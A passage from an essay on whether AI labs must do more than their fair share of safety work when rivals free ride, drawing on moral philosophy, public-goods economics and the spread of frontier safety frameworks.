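The case of the drowning children is the hardest one for the fair-share view. DiGiovanni gives a version designed to block any reply from Murphy. Two adults could each save one child by ruining a pair of shoes. One adult runs off. The other wades in, ruins her shoes and takes hold of the first child with her right arm. She can reach the second child with her left, but this would ruin her expensive watch. If both adults had complied, she would have lost only the shoes, so under Murphy's principle she may keep the watch and leave the second child to drown.

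Murphy accepts that his principle makes no special provision for emergencies. In passages that Schwenkenbecher quotes, he holds that saving the second child goes beyond duty, though anyone inclined to save the first would very likely want to save the second too, and should not try to lose that inclination. He argues that when someone stops after one rescue, we are horrified more by the "appalling character" their indifference reveals than by any sense that they acted terribly wrongly. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as more flexible. They say he allows that his principle may not cover some special emergencies, though it would cover repeated ones.

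If Murphy is right about our reaction to the pond case, we can infer little from it about AI companies. We may be reacting to the coldness of someone who can watch a child drown, and a board that declines to fund a twenty-first unit of research needn't be cold in that way.

His explanation is much less convincing when more people are involved. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) describes a case from Richard Arneson in which a hundred people are drowning and a hundred bystanders are standing next to a hundred life preservers. One bystander, Mel, throws a life preserver, which is her fair share, and stops. The other ninety-nine won't throw any. Whatever Mel's character, it is very hard to believe that she was permitted to stop when each further throw would have saved a life with almost no effort.

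Noggle thinks that every fixed limit on helping faces this problem, including limits that have nothing to do with fair shares. Suppose Alice has already sacrificed as much as such a limit can require, and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond. Under the limit, she may walk on. Noggle proposes instead that we must adopt other people's welfare as one of our serious, lasting aims. Someone with the serious, lasting aim of restoring her old house doesn't have to work on it at every opportunity, and may rest after an exhausting stretch. But if she never spent any time or money on it, we would doubt that she had the aim. On this account, a lab could turn down many good projects without doing wrong, but it could never treat its obligation to work on safety as finished for the year.

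Schwenkenbecher suggests that Murphy's question makes most sense for problems that persist or recur, such as poverty, where we need a lasting division of the burden. In a single emergency, fairness may count for less. Much safety work is ongoing, since labs will need new research and tests every year, so a limit on what each lab owes is more reasonable there than in the pond case. A limit is least reasonable when one lab can prevent an imminent and irreversible harm with little sacrifice, for example by sharing a method for detecting an attack that is already under way.

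### Bajaj's middle position

The emergency cases suggest that fairness is not an absolute bar to asking people to do more than their share. Horton argued that it would be odd to treat it as one. Objections from fairness are normally stronger or weaker depending on what is at stake, and they are sometimes outweighed. When the second rescue requires almost no sacrifice, the objection is weak and the child's life easily outweighs it, though a large enough sacrifice could reverse the result.

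Bajaj developed this idea in 2019 and called it Weighing. Agents weigh the value of fairness against the value of taking up the slack, and what they ought to do depends on the result. Bajaj rejects the fair-share view, which he calls Fair Shares, because of cases of dire need like the pond. He also rejects Slack-Taking, which he defines as the view that fairness has no bearing on whether someone must take up slack, because it understates how much fairness matters in practice when others default.

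For the labs, this means the size of the extra burden matters. A's extra loss is $2 million if B splits the missing work with it and $24 million if B gives nothing. As the loss grows, A's complaint gets stronger, and a larger public benefit is needed to outweigh it. Bajaj's view does not specify how much weight fairness should have against safety, so two people who both accept it could disagree about what A should do.

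The three views differ over how much the reason for C's absence matters. Suppose C has gone bankrupt through no fault of its own. It can no longer contribute, so the fair shares of A and B rise to 30 units each, and all three views imply that each owes 30 if it can bear it. Now suppose that C is rich and simply refuses. The public faces the same danger, and the extra 10 units are the same burden to A as before. A still owes 30 under Slack-Taking but only 20 under Fair Shares. Under Weighing it may owe 30 or less, because the extra work is now unfair as well as burdensome.

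Kugelberg and Stemplowska doubt that the unfairness will often make a difference. They hold that a person has a duty to help only when the need is very weighty and the burden of helping is small enough, and that unfairness is unlikely to cancel the duty once both conditions are met. If the burden is too great, it defeats the duty on its own. Weighing then makes a difference only in the cases in between, where the burden is not quite enough to excuse A but the burden and the unfairness together are. Such cases may be common among AI developers, since covering for a rival is seldom as easy as throwing a life preserver, and the benefits are much harder to predict.

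The most plausible form of the fair-share view weighs the unfairness of doing more than one's share against the need for help. It explains why a rescuer must save the second child, and it still gives A a reason to object when C's refusals become routine and burdensome.

### What a careful lab still owes

The fair-share view does not excuse a lab that has given less than its share, because a lab can complain about bearing C's costs only from the twenty-first unit onward.

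C's failure to do its share can also change how A should spend its 20 units. Under Murphy's principle, A must do as much good as it can within the limit, so it may not just pick the projects that are best for its reputation. Suppose that under full compliance A would have funded research and C would have funded an external evaluator, but C withdraws and the evaluator is about to close. If keeping the evaluator open would protect people better than A's last few research projects would, A should move the money from those projects to the evaluator. A then spends no more than before, but some of its money goes to work that C would have done.

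A should also call on C to pay. Schwenkenbecher credits Miller with observing that, while defaulters can still change their minds, those who comply can try to persuade them to do their share instead of doing it for them. A can publish what it has contributed, name the work that C has left undone and ask C to fund it. If A covers some of the gap in the meantime, it can also ask C for repayment, as defenders of slack-taking agree.

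If nobody has covered for C, C still owes the 20 units and should fund them as soon as it can. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that people who default may also have to compensate those whom their default has harmed. For the gravest risks from AI, though, compensation might come too late to help the victims.

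## The view that covering for free riders lets them do less

Cohen feared that people would do less if they could count on others to make up the difference. Economists have studied when that fear is justified. They ask how much people will pay towards a shared good when each can respond to what the others give.

Crowding out could not occur in the example of the three labs, because every unit was worth the same to C however many there already were, so C's choice did not depend on what A and B did. Crowding out can occur only if an extra unit matters less when there are already plenty. That condition is usually realistic, since a lab with no way to test for a danger needs the first good test far more than the tenth.

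### Two labs with 100 each

Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each has 100 to spend. A lab gives an amount g to safety goods and keeps 100 − g for its own products. G is the total that the two labs give. Each lab wants to make this as large as possible:

ln(100 − g) + ln(G)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit counts for less than the one before. Adding the logarithms of two numbers ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the numbers, so we can score an outcome for a lab by multiplying what it keeps by the total given.

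B takes A's gift as fixed. Each extra unit B gives raises the total, G, but reduces what B keeps. B stops giving when the two effects balance, which happens when the amount it keeps equals G. If A gives a, B's best reply is therefore (100 − a)/2. A reasons the same way, and their gifts are best replies to each other only when each gives 33.3. If the labs could make a binding agreement, both would do best by giving 50 each.

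Now suppose that A decides, as a matter of conscience, to give 60. B's best reply is 20.

| | A gives | B gives | Total | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Both labs give 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A gives 60 and B replies | 60 | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

A gives 26.7 more than it would alone, but B cuts its own gift by 13.3, so the total rises by only 13.3. The public is better protected than before. B gains more than it would from full cooperation, and A bears the whole burden.

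So in this model, covering for a rival is only half effective. A would have to give its entire 100 to match the total that the two labs reach by giving 50 each.

Other assumptions give a harsher result. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies people who maintain a computer system together, and assumes that each unit of effort costs a person the same however much they have already done. Each person then cuts back by one unit for every unit that someone else adds. The person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides.

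### Moving money between the donors

Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good* that when several people voluntarily pay for a single public good, a transfer of income among them leaves the total unchanged, even if some are much more inclined to give than others. A government therefore might not increase safety by moving money from B to A, even if A gives more willingly.

Suppose a transfer between the two labs leaves A with 120 and B with 80. Each lab still gives until the amount it keeps equals G. Together they keep 200 − G, which must equal 2G, so G is still 66.7 because it depends only on their combined budget of 200. A now gives 53.3 and B gives 13.3, so A spends the whole transfer on safety goods and B cuts its gift by the same amount. Warr's general proof also adds up the donors' budgets, so the total given doesn't depend on how income is divided among them.

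Labs can also offset public spending. If a government taxes each lab 10 and buys 20 units with the money, each lab gives 10 less and the total is still 66.7.

Warr notes that the result requires everyone who loses money to have already been giving at least that much, and that the proof doesn't extend directly to two or more separate public goods. The second limit applies to labs, which supply several kinds. In 1986, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that a large enough transfer does change the total, because it changes who contributes. If 40 moves from B to A, B stops giving and A gives 70, slightly more than the two gave together before.

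The model also assumes that donors care about their own gifts only for their effect on the total. Bernheim (1986) showed that this assumption has untenable implications. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) found that, under this assumption, the fraction of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grows, which is not how charity works. People evidently have other reasons to give, and so do labs, whose researchers may want to publish and whose customers may reward a good record. If B cared only about its own contribution and not about the total, it would give 50 whatever A did.

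*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which redistributing income left total contributions to the public good unchanged, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than his theory implies.

### A rival that already gives nothing

Left to itself, B gives a third of its budget. The question of slack first arose with C, which gives nothing. Suppose A's only rival is C, and C puts a quarter as much weight on the total as B does, so it maximises ln(100 − g) + ¼ ln(G).

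If A gave nothing, C would give 20. C gives less as A gives more, and stops once A gives 25. Since A would give 50 out of self-interest alone, its ordinary safety work has already displaced everything C would have done. If A then raises its gift from 50 to 60, the total rises by the full 10, because C is already giving nothing.

Crowding out is therefore a weaker objection to covering for C than it first appears. The labs most likely to respond by doing less are those that do a moderate amount of safety work, because they still have some to cut. A would do well to choose work that those labs would not have done themselves.

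### Weakest links and best shots

So far we have assumed that safety depends on the sum of what the labs contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and with a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest. Varian illustrates both with a city's defences. The city may have one wall, which protects it only as well as the wall's lowest point, or several walls, of which only the highest matters.

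Some AI risks depend on the lab with the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants help building a weapon will look for the capable model least likely to refuse, so one lab's poor safeguards can undo the good ones elsewhere. Suppose lab A and its rival C both contribute to safety, and the level of safety equals the smaller contribution. C will match A up to 20 but no further. If A contributes 60, safety stays at 20 and A has wasted 40.

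A's first 20 units do matter, because C will not give more than A does. Varian shows that weakest-link cases have many stable outcomes, including some in which everyone does very little because everyone else does. If one party moves first, those low outcomes are no longer stable, and the others match it up to the level that suits whoever cares least. To get beyond that level, somebody has to change C's incentives. Varian favours a legal standard of care, under which a party that falls short must pay for the harm if the system fails.

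Best-shot goods have the opposite problem. Suppose labs need only one reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and any lab can use the best method available. If A puts 60 into the search, B puts in nothing. B is free riding, but the 20 it would have spent on a weaker method would have added little. According to Varian's summary of Hirshleifer, it is generally efficient to leave such work to whoever can do it most cheaply. The main loss is the chance that B would have found something A missed.

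Most safety goods probably fall between these extremes. A second set of tests will catch some dangers that the first missed, but fewer than the first caught. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) extends the theory to intermediate cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed the prediction that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

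### Work that makes a rival's safety cheaper

In the cases where B cut back, A had done work that B would otherwise have wanted to do itself. A can also do work that makes B's efforts more effective.

In the earlier case, the labs' gifts add up and A gives 60. Suppose A also releases a free tool, such as software for monitoring AI agents, that halves the price B pays for each unit of safety. B's best reply then rises from 20 units to 70, which cost it 35, compared with the 20 it spent without the tool. The total rises from 80 units to 130.

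A scores 5,200 and B scores 8,450, so both do better than if they had each given 50 without the tool. These scores leave out what A spends on building the tool, but A would still do better than it would acting alone if it spent less than about 6 units.

The two kinds of work therefore have opposite effects on B. B can cancel a study it was planning if A completes it first, but B has reason to run more studies if A publishes a cheaper way to run them. Many releases do both. A published test, for example, is both finished work and a template for further tests, so it could lead B to do either less or more.

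Lowering the price of safety work has less effect on a rival like C, which hardly cares about safety. When A gives 60, C still gives nothing at half price, and begins to contribute only when the price falls below about 42 percent of the original. At a quarter of the original price, C supplies 32 units, which cost it 8. To get C to contribute, A would have to lower the price of safety work a great deal, for example by building the tool into software that C already uses.

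### What models of AI races add

The two labs above are not competing with each other. In a race, spending money and time on safety can also make a lab lose its lead. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this since at least 2016, when Armstrong and colleagues described several teams competing to build a transformative AI system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in the model chooses a level of safety, and greater safety slows it down. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that this could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

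A lab that can reach the same level of safety at lower cost might use the savings to go faster, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* raises the question of whether a cheap breakthrough in alignment would make AI systems safer if every developer learned of it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a forum post about the same model, concludes that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how developers use it.

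Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this effect in an illustrative model. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model assumes, based on a published scenario, that development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs did not change speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share they spend on capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore remains, whereas A obtained only half by giving more to B's cause.

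*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the threshold rises faster, the firms can safely sustain a higher speed, and mutual restraint becomes easier to maintain. But even very rapid progress on safety does not rule out a race. The results may differ partly because Gan's labs each fix a single speed, while the firms in this model can watch and respond to each other.

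Gan also asks what happens when one lab slows down alone. If it adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down too, cutting their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. If the lab slows down less, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the commercial prize.

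Sharing can even end the race in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real releases come late and leave things out. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers reliably increase safety only if those developers are much more careful than their competitors. Preliminary analysis in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that unequal investment in safety can encourage racing, because the side with the safer system has an extra reason to finish first.

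Rivals may also have commercial reasons to invest in safety, whatever A does. In Tsoy's supply chain, the firms that sell AI products bear some of the cost of failures, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition among these firms generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A Samaritan gives money to a man who could work but chooses not to. If she stopped, he would start working, but she would first have to watch him go hungry, so she keeps giving and he has no reason to change. As ProMarket explains, Buchanan thought she needed "strategic courage", the willingness to accept a loss now for a better arrangement later. He saw the same pattern in people who finance a public good and let free riders use it because excluding them would be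 too expensive.

B can exploit A in the same way. Suppose B announces first that it will give nothing, and A believes it. A's best reply is to give 50. B keeps its whole 100 and scores 5,000, the same as if both labs gave 50. Because A is willing to cover for it, B gains nothing by agreeing to share the work. If A's conscience leads it to give 60, B scores 6,000 and would turn the agreement down.

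*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows formally that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show the courage Buchanan wanted, which is the willingness to refuse help. Similarly, a lab that has publicly said it fears a catastrophe will struggle to convince C that it would leave a serious danger unaddressed.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. When the Samaritan withholds her money, the man who refused to work goes hungry, but if A showed the same courage by withholding safety work, most of the harm would fall on the public.

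### Giving on condition that others give

People who hold the crowding-out view generally conclude that a careful lab should contribute only if others do. Schwenkenbecher rejects this policy for climate change but sets out the case for it fairly. Withdrawing from a common effort reduces cooperation at first, but may increase it later by showing others that they cannot gain by exploiting those who contribute. This works only if they recognise the withdrawal as a penalty rather than more shirking. Some climate pledges were partly conditional in this way. Australia promised to cut emissions by 5 percent by 2020 whatever happened, and by 25 percent if the world reached an ambitious agreement.

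Refusing to contribute is a poor strategy for anyone who cares about the public. If A commits to giving nothing, B raises its contribution from 33.3 to 50. A's score rises to 5,000, but the total contribution falls from 66.7 to 50. Varian proves more generally that, when the outcome depends on the sum of contributions, letting one party commit first never raises the total and may lower it. If the parties must commit in turn, the one with the least to gain relative to its cost should go first.

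A promise to match works much better. Suppose A offers to give one unit for every unit B gives. Each unit B gives now adds two to the total, and B's best choice is to give 50. A gives 50 as well, and the total reaches 100. When A gave 60 unconditionally, the total was only 80.

The same offer fails with C. C gives 20 and A matches it, for a total of 40. That is less than the 50 A would have given on its own and the 60 it could have given out of conscience. In this model, matching raises the total only if the rival puts at least a third as much weight on safety as on its own budget. A cannot observe that weight, so it has to judge it from how the rival has behaved.

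A could try to limit the damage by guaranteeing 50 units and offering to match anything C adds. The public is then sure of 50 units, but C gives nothing, since the guarantee already provides as much as C wants to pay for.

Schwenkenbecher argues that it is wrong to refuse to contribute when a great deal is at stake and the refusal will probably just leave others contributing nothing. Others may also copy the refusal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A lab that withholds safety work to punish a rival that is behind might make that rival more reckless.

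A conditional promise also works only if each lab can see whether the others have kept their side. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can keep both firms restrained now, but restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Labs can easily check whether a rival has published a paper or paid into a joint fund, but they would find it harder to check whether it has put good researchers on shared work.

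The risk of setting conditions depends on what A is offering. If A is offering half the funding for an inspection body that is useless until complete, it loses nothing by waiting until others commit. Withholding a tool that makes B's safety work cheaper is usually a mistake, since B would then do less of that work. And if A has found a flaw that attackers could soon exploit in every lab's models, delaying to bargain exposes the public to the attack.

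A government could impose the condition itself, so A would not have to threaten anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests one way. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance from a company they jointly owned, every developer would in effect have to buy into a joint venture on safety research.

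## The view that a careful lab's example draws rivals upward

In the crowding-out models, lab B does less safety work when lab A does more, because B cares only about the resources it keeps and the total amount of safety work. On the race-to-the-top view, B also cares how it compares with A. If engineers and customers prefer the more careful lab, B is worse off whenever it falls behind, so A can get B to do more by doing more itself.

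Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of this view. In his September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, he describes trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. In a fuller account that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once a lab publishes them, that responsible practices attract talent and so push rivals to match them, and that detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He denies that this "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

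Amodei also claims that a company run this way can leave the world at less risk than if the company had never existed. That is true only if its rivals improve enough to outweigh the risks from the company's own models and any speed it adds to the race.

### When B loses by falling behind

The example of two labs with 100 each can include a penalty for falling behind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that B loses half a unit in recruits and customers for each unit by which it trails A.

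| A gives | B's reply without the penalty | Total | B's reply with the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 100 |

With the penalty, B matches A up to 50. Each lab then scores 5,000, the same as under a binding agreement. A gets 4,444 when each lab acts alone, so this crowding in gives it a selfish reason to go first.

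Once A gives more than 50, its example stops working. B cuts its own gift by one unit for every unit A adds, because safety goods are now plentiful enough that B would rather accept the penalty than give another unit. The penalty also has little effect on C, which puts a quarter as much weight on the total. When A gives 50, C gives nothing unless the penalty for each unit of shortfall is more than two-thirds of a unit. A lab whose staff and customers care little about safety is unlikely to face a penalty that large.

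### How an example might spread

Published methods are the simplest channel, because they work even if B doesn't care about its reputation. They make safety cheaper for B, like the free tool that halved B's price. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies now use classifiers similar to its own against bioweapons requests. These programs screen what users ask and what the model answers.

But a rival can learn only part of what it needs from a paper. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the rest in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get companies that resell its models to use the classifiers too. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and Karnofsky doubts they would have done so if Anthropic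 had not made a public commitment.

The second channel is hiring. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an obvious interest in believing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support, citing research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or their relations with regulators.

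Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, likes this mechanism but sees a flaw in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that someone who wants to work at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may praise a safety practice for that reason. The rival then overestimates how much recruits care about the practice. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But they may not last if the rival later learns that its recruits would have come without the practice.

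Amodei says only that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to want one that doesn't leak its data, but much less reason to pay for research that protects strangers. Some users resent caution. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, takes its title from one user's reply to Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. The user hoped Google would crush the company. People who reply to executives online are a poor sample of customers, but replies like this give rivals little reason to copy the delay.

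The remaining channel is public information about risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it went ahead with them. Karnofsky hopes other companies will commit to publishing similar reports. Outsiders could then compare them, and a good report from Anthropic would put pressure on the others to make theirs good. He adds that how much pressure it creates depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

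### Extra supply as a strategy

On this view, supplying more than a fair share is a strategy as well as a duty. A may owe the extra units because people are in danger, but it also expects those units to change what B and C do. If the extra work attracts recruits and customers, A's burden is smaller than it appears, and A has less reason to complain of unfairness. Supporters of the fair-share view can also recommend the strategy, since they object only to making it compulsory.

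The strategy can favour different projects from those a lab would choose if it were taking up the slack. A lab covering for C should do whatever C has left undone, whereas a lab that wants C to follow it should choose work that C can see and has the resources to copy, and that recruits will talk about. Keeping an old set of tests up to date may protect more people than a striking new commitment, but it attracts few recruits.

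Amodei defends Anthropic's sincerity by pointing to choices that lost it money. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that his examples include holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a lab means what it says, but they also show rivals that following its example is expensive, which makes rivals less likely to do so.

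### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, would start a race to the top. The policy was the first frontier safety framework, a document setting out how a company will test its most advanced models for severe dangers and what safeguards it will use. Its commitments were conditional. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or halt development if it could not do so in time.

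A safety framework covers a lab's own models, so the lab owes much of what it promises anyway. But other labs can also use the published text as a template, and many have produced something like it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

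It is harder to say how many of them were copying Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have been responding to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic developed its policy with METR, which published a broader proposal later the same month, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Karnofsky had worked with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea.

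Governments then began to ask for frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve have done so. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, after the Seoul pledge.

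Since then, laws have given companies another reason to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union. Anthropic also has a compliance framework, separate from its voluntary policy. A document that a company writes to satisfy a legal requirement is not evidence that a rival's example influenced the company.

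The example may have helped shape the law, however. Williams and Freund say that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has found that officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they can more easily require what companies already do. If that is right, A's example can affect C through legislation even if C never loses a recruit because of it. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a halt to development in certain circumstances. Amodei combines example with calls for legislation, and he has asked governments to make other labs match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

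The order of announcements can also exaggerate Anthropic's influence on OpenAI. OpenAI proposed its own limits on AI development only hours after Amodei's November essay, but InfoQ reports that it had published a new safety framework on 18 November and that its chief scientist had proposed an industry-wide measure of AI capability on 22 November. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. The two companies were probably influencing each other, and both were responding to the same rapid progress in AI.

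### What the frameworks commit companies to

Adopting a safety framework can mean very little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. If the race to the top were working well, companies would be closing that gap, since at least one of them has already put each of these practices in writing. The gap is widest in governance, which includes audits and board oversight. Other industries have used such arrangements for decades, so a lack of known methods can't explain why AI companies haven't adopted them.

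The leader also isn't always the best company to copy. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models scored highest. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than Anthropic on external audits. Both promise a review about once a year, but Anthropic's covers only whether it followed its own procedures, while G42 also promises to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

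Some commitments have weakened over time. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August its framework said only that the company "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. All these scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

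### Version 3 and the promise to halt

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, which was to halt development when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

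The old commitment always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. Another says that people chose careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of this. If the critics are right, the change also weakens the hiring channel, because recruits have less reason to choose a lab for a practice it may later abandon.

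In its review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic reported that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and that other companies had adopted similar standards. But Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had reached a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That consensus largely did not form, because the tests did not give clear answers. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that it is high.

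A lab can publish everything it knows about a danger and still give its rivals no compelling reason to spend money on addressing it. This is a serious problem for the idea that disclosures will put pressure on them.

The record suggests that example works best for practices that don't threaten a lab's position in the market, such as publishing a framework or blocking certain requests. Halting development might threaten it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic is not the only lab to have backed away from a pledge to pause. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In Gan's model, by contrast, the other labs slow down when one lab does, but Gan assumes that all labs bear the same risk of catastrophe and take it into account.

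Version 3 also puts the race to the top in writing. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort, it promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed it. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to promise the same. If they did, one lab's improvement would spread to the others, although some lab would still have to develop it first. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, but the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments do not cover.

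A lab's example can also lower its rivals' standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering the same transparency in return. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had already, in 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company was going to pause for long on its own, so the old promise did little good. He thinks that abandoning it at the last moment would have set a worse example than revising it openly.

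### Whether leading also speeds up the race

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A lab can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite the company's many mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade, because Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and its rivals respond by joining both races. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence.

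Amodei had addressed this in October, replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of nine Anthropic decisions included computing deals worth $500 billion and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei says that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment about second place better.

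Even if Amodei is right that leading gives a developer more influence, it could still reduce the developer's net benefit. Suppose that moving from second place to first raises the good a developer does by example from 7 to 10, but raises the harm it does by speeding up the race from 2 to 6. Its net benefit falls from 5 to 4. Amodei could answer that rivals would race just as hard without Anthropic, since he considers it infeasible to stop AI development. That would make the harm from leading small, but it is hard to reconcile with his admission that being ahead accelerates the field. The case for staying in front depends on the size of both effects, and nobody has measured either.

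### Whether the top is high enough

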